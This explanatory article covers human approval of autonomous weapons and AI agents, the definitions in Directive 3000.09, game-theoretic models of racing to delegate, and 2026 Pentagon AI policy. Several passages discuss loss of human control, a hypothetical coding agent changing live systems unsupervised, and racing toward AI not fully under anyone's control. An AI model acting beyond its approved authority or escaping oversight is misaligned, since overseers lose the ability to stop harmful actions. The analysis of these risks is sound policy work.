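# Race dynamics and human oversight of autonomous AI agents in high-stakes settings

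## What it means for an AI system to act without human approval

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that derive their rules from patterns in large amounts of data, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Some AI systems only answer questions or sort information. Others take actions, such as steering a drone or changing the software that a company runs on. An AI system acts without human approval when it takes an action that no person has specifically agreed to beforehand.

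Two military examples show the difference. The US military finds and attacks targets with software called Maven Smart System. CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes how it works in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* AI models detect possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark each with a yellow box on the screen. An officer clicks on one, compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and then orders the strike.

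In a reported Ukrainian test, ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck without human input in the decision to attack. Small Wars Journal (2026) traces the report to one Ukrainian drone developer, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. The evidence is better for a Russian strike that killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Ukrainian investigators concluded operators had programmed a small drone to fly to a particular petrol station and choose its exact target there, most likely propane tanks. It crashed into a wall on the way in, and because the drones had no antennas, nobody could have called it off.

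Maven, as described here, is a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends targets or courses of action for a person to accept or reject. An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running code or directing equipment, but it may still need human approval before each step. Delegation is the further decision to give a system the authority to act rather than only advise. It matters most in high-stakes settings, where a wrong action can kill people, start or widen a conflict, or cause irreversible damage.

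### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officials usually describe the human role by its place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system, once activated, acts without further human intervention.

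The best-known official definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a first version from 2012. The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target, and it defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. It does not use "loop" phrases such as "human in the loop".

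The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 text had "human operator", but the change makes little difference because the new version defines an operator as a person. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may do much else by itself, including finding and tracking possible targets, ranking the selected ones and timing the shot.

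The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches each category of weapon to a human's place in the loop. Semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which a person can monitor and halt, have a human on the loop, and fully autonomous weapons have a human out of the loop. The briefing contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones, but the directive's glossary counts supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon, so a weapon can be autonomous even if a person can halt it.

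Whether the operator or the machine selects the targets depends largely on how precisely the operator has to choose. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a particular model of tank is not. An officer who sends a weapon against "that column on the road" has selected its targets, while an officer who sends it to look for "any tank of this type" has left the selection to the machine.

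A drone that attacks without a radio link may still be acting with human approval. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes a report about a Ukrainian crew flying a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The crew checked the camera image against a map, agreed on a building and locked the drone onto it. The drone lost its signal on the way down and continued the attack on its own. This fits the semi-autonomous category because people had already chosen the building. The ten drones in the reported test also flew without a link, but no person had chosen what they would hit.

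### "Human judgment" and "human control"

Directive 3000.09 requires that the design of both kinds of weapon let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgment concerns how, when, where and why people use the weapon. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy it, and the weapon can then operate autonomously. The directive therefore does not require a person to approve each strike, though readers often think it does.

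The Department of Defense requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force, along with realistic testing, trained operators and controls that operators can readily understand. A weapon must also complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain more input from an operator. But the department does not specify how much judgment is appropriate, and for some weapons a person may make the last decision well before the weapon finds a target.

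In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", but the directive contains no such rule. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that people misread the original version, with advocacy groups seeming to think that the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots and many inside the Pentagon believing that autonomous weapons were prohibited. Lawfare points out that the directive only determines which weapons need an extra round of senior review, and neither bans nor permits any particular type.

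Many states and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition. Its supporters generally want a person to understand the circumstances of an attack well enough to foresee what the weapon will hit, and to be able to prevent an attack that would be wrong. Their concern is partly legal. Kramer reports that rights groups and the Red Cross believe autonomous weapons in effect leave robots to interpret international law when they decide what is a legitimate target.

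Suppose a commander sends twenty munitions to hunt for tanks in a valley for two hours. This could satisfy the Pentagon's standard if the commander has studied the valley, knows how the munitions perform and has set the limits of time and place. It fails a strict reading of meaningful human control because nobody has considered any of the twenty attacks individually. It might pass a looser reading if the valley is small and empty enough for the commander to know what the munitions will encounter. The two standards can therefore give the same answer in simple surroundings, but they give different answers as the area grows, the time lengthens and the presence of civilians becomes possible.

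### Functions, authority and the chance to intervene

People debating autonomy often conflate three separate questions: which functions a machine performs, who has the authority to act, and whether a person could still intervene in time.

The functions are the steps of the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. A machine may search for targets, identify them, choose among them and carry out the strike, or do only some of these. Nearly all of the chain can be automatic while a person keeps authority. Rozouvan (2026), in *Special Report*, describes this arrangement in software from Palantir, the company behind Maven. A human operator approves a target, and the system connects the sensor that found it to the weapon that will hit it. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved the target on a phone or tablet.

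Authority can also pass to a machine while a person keeps the power to stop it. The Department of Defense describes a supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That is a condition about time. An operator with a working stop button and two seconds to use it is on the loop in name only. (Whether people review a machine's choices well when they do have the time is a further matter.)

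A human authorizes the launch of a "fire and forget" homing missile but has no chance to intervene afterwards. The operator selects an aircraft and launches, and the missile follows the target by itself. The directive classes such missiles as semi-autonomous only if crews use them in a way that makes it as likely as possible that, when the missile's seeker switches on, the only targets within its view are those the operator selected. The classification therefore depends partly on training and tactics. If a crew fired the same missile towards a crowded patch of sky to hit whatever it found, the missile would be selecting its own target.

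A landmine is a far simpler machine with a far smaller human role. It does not search, and it cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. It explodes when something presses on it, perhaps years after the person who laid it has gone. If exploding under whoever steps on it counts as "selecting" a target, a mine meets the wording of the definition without any AI. The directive excludes mines from its scope, which avoids the question, but the example still shows that even a very simple device can operate with no human in the loop.

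Some loitering munitions, which circle in the air before they dive and explode, are autonomous, and others are not. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the definition excludes those that wait for a good moment to hit a target a person chose in advance. A munition that searches an area for its own targets is autonomous. Ukraine's military intelligence service reports that the Russian V2U can search for and select targets using AI, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The agency suggests that the V2U compares its camera's view with stored images. This assessment comes from a country at war with Russia, though it rests partly on recovered hardware. If such a munition had a radio link that let an operator abort the dive, it would have a human on the loop but would still be autonomous.

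The Zaporizhzhia drone is harder to classify. Its operators chose the petrol station, and the drone was to choose the tanks. One could argue that the drone was semi-autonomous because the station was the target and the tanks were only the aiming point. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert whom Kramer quotes, called it "a preprogrammed tool" trained to track specific objects. Kramer nevertheless treats it as fully autonomous, and contrasts it with earlier drones on which AI takes over only after a remote pilot has picked the target. The disagreement is about how precisely a person must specify a target for the choice to count as theirs.

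Suppose a company gives a coding agent, which writes and runs software, standing permission to change its live systems. At night the agent finds a fault, writes a correction, tests it and installs it. No engineer approves that specific change, because the engineers approved a class of changes in advance, much as the commander in the valley approved a class of targets. They are on the loop only if somebody is watching and can stop a harmful change before it takes effect; reading the log the next morning is not enough. The same permission can be routine where the agent might break a web page that is easy to restore, and high-stakes where it might delete the only copy of a hospital's records.

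Directive 3000.09 does not apply to this agent because it binds only the Pentagon and excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. When the Pentagon issued the 2023 version, Michael Horowitz, then head of the policy office responsible for it, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems. Yet coding agents are now ordinary tools, and CSIS notes that many technology companies report using them for most of their software development, overseen by human engineers.

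### The dispute over what counts as an autonomous weapon

Some governments define autonomy much more narrowly than others. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher level intent and direction" and whose individual actions might be unpredictable. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, objects that this comes close to requiring a self-aware machine. Under the British definition, neither the V2U nor a landmine would qualify as autonomous. A government that defines autonomy this narrowly could renounce autonomous weapons without giving up anything it owns or plans to buy.

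Other critics think the American definition, or at least the usual reading of it, is too narrow. Bondar and Mande (2026), in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, argue that officials look for autonomy in the drone or missile while the important decisions are moving into the software that commands it. This software can combine sensor data, assign targets and determine when to strike, and they expect it will soon do so without a human in the loop. They want the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs in a munition or on a server.

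Bondar and Mande acknowledge that the present definition already depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. But the directive applies only to weapon systems, a term it leaves to a separate Pentagon dictionary to define. If targeting software is not a weapon system, the directive does not cover it, however much the software decides. Bondar and Mande's remedy is also problematic, because at one point they would cover any agent in the military whose actions "can lead to a kill". That might include Maven even when an officer approves every strike, and perhaps much intelligence software too. Their formal definition is narrower and easier to defend. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update rather than an overhaul, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 has ordered a revision of the directive.

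### Three disputed claims

Wider arguments about AI systems that act without approval depend on three claims, one of which is that competition weakens human approval. Race dynamics are the pressure each competitor feels to give up caution because a rival might gain by moving first or faster. Bondar and Mande express this pressure when they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and that the United States cannot keep up "by deliberating". Earlier in the same paper, however, they write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, so a rival's lead can evidently shape policy before anyone has established how large it is.

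The claim that autonomy brings decisive speed is a separate one. Bondar and Mande compare the advantage of building the command software first to that of building the first nuclear weapon, and attribute the advantage to speed, scale and tempo. The claim could be false even if competitors believe it and act on it.

The remaining claim concerns which decisions people may delegate at all. Some objections to delegation are about reliability. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei allowed that autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence, but refused to let the Pentagon use the company's AI models in fully autonomous ones because today's systems are "simply not reliable enough". Better technology could answer that objection, but it would not satisfy people who hold that a machine should never decide to kill a human being, however accurate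 it is. Protective decisions, which are made against an imminent threat such as an incoming missile, raise the question differently because waiting for approval can itself cause deaths. The Pentagon already exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attack from the extra senior review, so long as they select objects and not people as their targets.

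## Why competition can push human approval aside

Human approval takes time because a person has to receive the information, understand it and answer. Meanwhile, a rival whose machines need no approval may fire or release its product first. A commander or chief executive who would rather keep approval can therefore come under pressure to drop it, even if nobody is reckless. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show how this pressure works and when it should disappear.

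### A game with two rivals

Suppose two rival militaries, A and B, must each decide whether to keep human approval for a certain kind of attack or delegate it to machines. If both keep approval, each gets a payoff of 3. If both delegate, neither is faster than the other and both have less control over their forces, so each gets 2. If only one delegates, it gets 4 and the slower side gets 0. (The numbers are only an illustration.) Delegation also causes accidents, such as attacks on the wrong target, and *c* is the cost that the delegating side expects to bear from them. A's payoffs are then:

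| | B keeps approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 3 | 0 |
| A delegates | 4 − *c* | 2 − *c* |

If B keeps approval, A gains by delegating when 4 − *c* > 3, that is, when *c* is below 1. If B delegates, A gains by delegating when 2 − *c* > 0, that is, when *c* is below 2. The same conditions apply to B.

When *c* is below 1, each side does better by delegating, whatever the other does. Both therefore delegate and get 2 − *c*, although both would have got 3 by keeping human approval. With *c* at 0.5, each gets 1.5 instead of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides can understand this and still be stuck, and a promise to keep approval is unreliable because each side does better by breaking it.

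When *c* is between 1 and 2, each side does best by copying the other. Mutual restraint and mutual delegation are both stable, but both sides prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A does better by delegating once it thinks the chance that B will delegate is higher than *c* − 1. That threshold is 20% if *c* is 1.2 and 80% if *c* is 1.8. A rumour that B has already delegated can therefore lead A to delegate, and B to copy A. Bondar and Mande's warning that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems could have this effect whether or not it is accurate.

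When *c* is above 2, keeping approval is best whatever the rival does, and competition creates no pressure at all.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives the general test for when mutual defection is the only stable outcome among identical players and leaves them all worse off. This happens exactly when defecting is always better for each player and everyone would gain if all held back. The game meets both conditions only when *c* is below 1. Dasdan also draws on older work showing that the temptation to defect can grow with the number of players, since each one bears a smaller share of the harm it causes.

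But rivals usually meet more than once. Suppose *c* is 0, which makes the temptation strongest, and each side threatens to delegate forever if the other does so once. A side that cheats gains 1 in the first round and loses 1 in every later round. Restraint holds if both sides value the next round at least half as much as the present one and notice cheating at once. Slower detection weakens the threat. If each round is worth 90% of the one before, restraint holds when cheating is detected after six rounds but not after seven. Human approval is particularly hard to check from outside because a drone that waits for an operator may look the same as one that does not, and a software update can switch a drone from one to the other.

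### Accident costs that fall on other people

The term *c* includes only what the delegating side expects to lose. Suppose that each side's delegation also makes outsiders, such as civilians in a neutral country, lose 5. With *c* at 0.5, A still gets 3.5 by delegating and 3 by keeping approval if B keeps approval, and 1.5 and 0 if B delegates. Both sides therefore delegate, and the outsiders lose 10. Raising their loss to 500 would not change either comparison. Harm that A's accidents do to B also has no effect on either side's choice, because A does not bear it and B suffers it whichever option B chooses.

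Economists call such a cost an externality. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models competition between AI developers, treats it as one part of the incentive to race, separate from impatience and the wish to beat a rival. The distinction matters for policy because a law could make the delegating side bear some of this cost. If that side had to pay just 2 of the 5 that outsiders lose, *c* would rise from 0.5 to 2.5 and keeping approval would become the best choice. Such a law would be harder to apply to states, which rarely face a court that can make them pay.

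This problem has already occurred. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes how criminal groups have stolen and used cyberweapons that the US government developed, exposing people around the world to a danger they did not help create.

### Racing for a single prize

In the two-player game, each side either keeps human approval or drops it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each choosing how many precautions to take. Human approval would be one such precaution if it slowed a team down.

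Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters much more than corner-cutting.

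Now suppose every team knows every team's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.3. To overtake, the second team must set its safety level at least 0.3 below the leader's. At maximum enmity, losing is worth nothing to the second team, so it will try this as long as it would still have any chance of success. The leader can stop it only by cutting its own safety level to 0.3, which means accepting a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so the leader takes more risk when its lead is small.

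Knowing rivals' positions can raise the danger. With two teams, maximum enmity and µ at 2, the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give no risk of disaster if no team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risks, and 42% if all capabilities are public. Halving the enmity lowers those two risks to 19% and 23%. With five teams at maximum enmity, the risk is 60% even when no team knows any capability.

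Public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little, so the ranking does not always hold. The model also assumes that only one team can win, that any added safety slows a team down, and that no team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the last assumption, arguing that some leaders might risk everyone's death if the alternative were losing.

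### When safer technology brings more risk-taking

Better engineering can make matters worse. In the two-player game, suppose engineers improve autonomous weapons so much that *c*, the expected loss from accidents, falls from 2.5 to 0.9. Before the improvement, both sides kept human approval and each got 3. Afterwards, both delegate and each gets 1.1. Even if the weapons never caused an accident, each side would get only 2.

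Stafford and colleagues study this effect, known as risk compensation, in a race between two states that learn about a new technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. Deploying the stronger version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states.

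In one example from the model, enmity is fairly low and one state starts ahead. If the risk of disaster from deploying the strongest version is below about 17%, both states always deploy it. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind stays out unless it catches up. Above about 20%, the leader waits too, and if the states draw level, they use only the weaker version. An improvement that cuts the risk of a single deployment from 21% to 16% can therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. These are the safest stable outcomes in the model, so real rivals could do worse.

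Further safety improvements eventually do reduce the danger, once the rivals are already deploying the strongest version and have no more caution to give up. They reach this point sooner when enmity is high, because bitter rivals will deploy the strongest version even when the technology is more dangerous. Safety research therefore backfires most between moderately hostile rivals.

The model also gives a more complicated account of close races than *Racing to the Precipice* does. A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile waits, and the danger grows if it catches up. The danger falls, however, when the laggard catching up is capable and very hostile, the kind that cuts corners to stay in contention.

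Leaders faced this kind of trade-off long before AI. President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that a breakdown in communications would not delay the response. He knew this raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command". Militaries now consider delegating to machines for the same reason he delegated to commanders.

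### The security dilemma

International relations scholars call a similar problem the security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950. In Robert Jervis's 1978 definition, many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. In the two-player game, A may delegate only to protect itself, but B's payoff still drops from 3 to 0 if B does not respond. According to Dasdan, Jervis analysed the problem both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt, another name for an assurance game. The security dilemma therefore does not by itself mean that restraint must fail.

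Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applies the idea to speed. He quotes Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, who asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if competitors "go to Terminators" and these make faster decisions, "even if they're bad", while American machines still only help humans. The worry is that a side might have to match its rival's speed even though both would make better decisions more slowly. If both automate, neither gains an advantage, and both have less control over the fighting.

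Making one side less secure is not always bad for the world, though. Scharre cites Charles Glaser's point that making a rival less secure may deter it from attacking, and that competing can be rational even if the rival will respond. A security dilemma is harmful when the response leaves both sides worse off, which depends on the payoffs in each case.

### Can rivals hold each other back?

Several models from 2026 examine whether rivals that can respond to each other might choose restraint for selfish reasons. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, and when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. "Pacing" means developing no faster than safety knowledge allows.

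The result depends on how dangerous racing is. Let *g* be the speed at which safety advances, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Let α measure how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how much a rival's progress lowers it. When the danger is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not. Between the two values both are stable, as in an assurance game. With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. In one example with the danger at 0.9, a firm with a small lead over a rival that never slows gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down for a while, so it keeps racing.

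In the low range, both firms earn more from racing together than from pacing together, so this case is less like a prisoner's dilemma than it looks. When both would earn more from pacing together, the threat of a permanent race can sustain pacing, much as it does in the repeated two-player game. But the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so a race that suits both of them could still be terrible for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted social losses too.

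Secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and in some cases the firms continue to restrain their pace only if that delay is short. This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowledge is dangerous, but that paper models a single contest, in which a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. When the same rivals keep competing, a team has a reason not to cut corners if the other can see it doing so. Openness about whether a military still requires human approval should therefore help more than openness about how good its weapons are.

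*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two unequal states that each choose to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or to pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both, but pausing makes a state less likely to win. Both pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it too little, especially when they are close to level. At intermediate levels of fear, each state might be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do so, or the leader might pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

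That last outcome cannot occur in a game between identical players, and it is awkward for anyone who hopes a leading power can set an example. Roussel and colleagues are still fairly optimistic, because they think fear of uncontrolled AI is rising. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. They estimated the 15% figure themselves from surveys of experts, and the catastrophe they consider is much larger than most accidents with an autonomous weapon. The shared fear that sustains their moratorium may therefore not be there to sustain human approval for individual attacks.

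### Evidence from an experiment and from experts

People may not act like the rational players in models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player forward one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

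Participants often chose unsafe development even in the 90% group. The researchers had predicted that people would behave more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Participants' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The most reliable was that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development right after their opponent did.

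The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead made unsafe choices less likely after both players had chosen safely, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and only barely. The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show how much risk competition added. Its results suggest that people in a race respond more to what their rival does than to the size of the danger. That fits an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma, in which the rival's last move would not matter to a player thinking only of the current round.

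Experts on AI risk take the problem seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 of them from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the participants, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks within their expertise, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

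The experts rated the severity of "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, at an average of 3.49 out of 5. That was level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks, the highest-rated risks. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no additional measures. With practical, cost-effective measures, the estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest drops in the study.

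The 16.6% figure covers financial losses of more than $100 billion as well as events that kill more than a million people, so it is not the experts' estimate of the chance of mass death. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. When participants could choose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. The study is good evidence that specialists regard racing as dangerous, but the survey did not cover human approval in particular or which measures would work.

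### Is it really an arms race?

Scharre argues that military competition in AI is not an arms race. He uses political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires rivalry to make the military spending of two or more countries grow abnormally fast. Normal growth is about 4% to 5% a year after inflation, while arms races bring growth above 10% and sometimes as high as 25%. In 2020 the Pentagon spent an estimated $5 billion on AI research and development, about 0.7% of its budget, so doubling it would have increased total spending by less than 1%. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and described an "adoption competition" over which military can make best use of the technology. He also describes AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

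This is a good objection to the phrase and to comparisons with the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. It weakens the argument about human approval much less, because the two-player game does not depend on how much the rivals spend, and removing an approval step may save money. Scharre himself thinks competition could lead militaries to cut corners on testing and to lose control over the pace of war.

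In Foreign Affairs (2019), Scharre argued that the danger for each country was less that it would fall behind than that the perception of a race would prompt everyone to deploy unsafe systems. This is right in an assurance game, where believing that the rival will delegate is enough to make delegation the best choice. Calmer language would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because delegation is the best choice there whatever the rival does.

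### Commanders want weapons that work

Another objection is that militaries have strong reasons of their own to be careful. A weapon that attacks the wrong target can kill people on the side that launched it, and commanders want control over their forces. In the game, *c* may therefore be well above 2.

But militaries also tolerate many accidents. Scharre notes that accidents killed over 5,000 US service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. Developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could. Because the pressure came from a budget deadline rather than a foreign rival, the case shows that a military's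 interest in reliable equipment can give way even without a race. It also shows why *c* is hard to know in advance, since nobody has accident figures for a new weapon.

The same uncertainty appears in Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang's *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which covers conflicts other than wars between great powers, including civil and proxy wars. Such conflicts could encourage hasty AI deployment because the fighters are short of time and resources. In a long war, a weakened state might also use AI to replace officials and officers it has lost. Human approval could then disappear because too few people are left to give it, whatever the enemy is doing.

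Kempkey and colleagues call the pressure to deploy "plausible but highly conditional". It depends on how much speed and capability safe systems give up, whether that loss outweighs the fighters' preference for predictable weapons, and whether these fighters get highly capable AI at all. The effect of replacing people could even reverse if AI helped human decision-makers and left them in charge. The researchers consider the whole link between smaller wars and loss of control over AI too speculative to quantify, which seems right.

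Commanders' interest in reliable weapons can delay delegation, but it does not permanently protect human approval, which is only one way to get reliability. A careful commander will keep a person in the loop while machines make many mistakes. As the machines improve, the commander has less reason to do so, and *c* falls towards the range where competition determines the outcome.

### A race can defeat its own purpose

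*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that building powerful technology without safeguards does not make a country more secure, although states usually justify racing on those grounds. In the near term, AI can help attackers spread false information and carry out cyberattacks, and in the long term it may not be fully under anyone's control. The history of chemical weapons offers some support for this argument. Germany was interested in them during the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Scharre writes that the result was more suffering on both sides and no significant military advantage for either.

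This argument is strongest when both sides can copy each other quickly. It shows that mutual delegation may be worse than mutual restraint, but that is already true in a prisoner's dilemma, where the rivals delegate anyway. To change a state's choice, a critic has to show that delegating is a mistake even if the rival holds back. The disagreement therefore depends on how much a side gains by delegating alone. If the lone delegator in the game got 2.9 instead of 4, because extra speed seldom decided anything, A would do best to keep approval as long as B did, even if delegation caused no accidents. The Center for a New American Security, the research institute where Scharre works, has argued by contrast that whoever leads in AI first will gain advantages that build on each other until nobody can catch up, in which case the lone delegator's payoff should be higher than 4.

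## How military rivalry is changing human control of weapons and targeting

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of defence, issued a six-page AI strategy memorandum for the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War (2026). He told commanders and senior officials that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and "therefore speed wins". They had to accept, he wrote, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

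Hegseth did not define alignment, which usually means getting an AI system to do what people intend. In terms of the two-player game, he was claiming that *c*, the expected loss from accidents, is smaller than the loss from being slow, but he gave no estimate of either.

### What the January memorandum changed

Hegseth focused mostly on how quickly the military adopts AI. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and monthly reports on how quickly seven leading projects were moving. Military exercises that make no serious use of AI and autonomous systems now face a budget review. None of these measures limits how long an officer may take to approve a strike. A military could buy software within a month and still have a person approve every attack.

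The danger to human approval is less direct. Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and he lists testing and certification among the things that slow the department down. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, a comment published by the University of Oxford, points out that Directive 3000.09, which requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons, is internal policy and not statute. Read literally, the memorandum would let the board waive that testing. It is unclear whether Hegseth intended this, because he never mentions the directive and most of his list concerns ordinary delays, such as in hiring, contracting and data sharing.

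One of the seven projects, Agent Network, comes closer to the use of force. It aims to develop AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Decision support leaves the choice to a person, but "kill chain execution" could mean that an agent passes an approved target to a gun crew or that it picks the target itself. Hegseth did not say at which step a person must agree.

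He also ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to every AI services contract within 180 days. Suppliers could then no longer forbid uses that the law allows.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* makes a stronger accusation, that the memorandum "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Nothing in the memorandum does this, though it orders all existing AI policy guidance to be brought into line with the new strategy, which might lead officials to weaken the requirement later. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the directive containing the requirement as current policy, and the defence secretary must by law tell Congress about any change to it within 30 days. Human Rights Watch's concern that haste conflicts with careful judgment is better founded.

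Hegseth justified the strategy almost entirely by competition, and Rosen reads it as part of a push to outpace China. Yet Hegseth did not name China, Russia or any foreign programme. He wrote that the United States already leads its adversaries, and he attributed the pace of the race to American companies. His other motives included impatience with bureaucracy and a dislike of what he called "social ideology" in AI models. The memorandum is therefore good evidence that American leaders believe they are in a race and make policy accordingly, but poor evidence that any rival has gained by dropping human approval. In an assurance game, however, the belief alone would be enough to lead a country to loosen human control.

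### An order to accelerate and a new command

In June 2026 President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). At a Senate hearing in May, Senator Joni Ernst had worried that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace Directive 3000.09 was not written to handle, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese analysis of American military AI. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating". He cited the growing capability of the weapons, changing threats and lessons from the war with Iran. Only the changing threats clearly involve rivalry, and an update could as easily tighten the rules as loosen them.

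At the time of the hearing, the administration was asking to raise the budget of a Pentagon working group on autonomy from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. That request is eleven times Scharre's estimate of Pentagon spending on AI research and development in 2020, though the two figures may not cover the same things. Scharre argued against calling this an arms race partly because so little money was involved, and that argument would need revisiting if Congress approved anything close to $55 billion.

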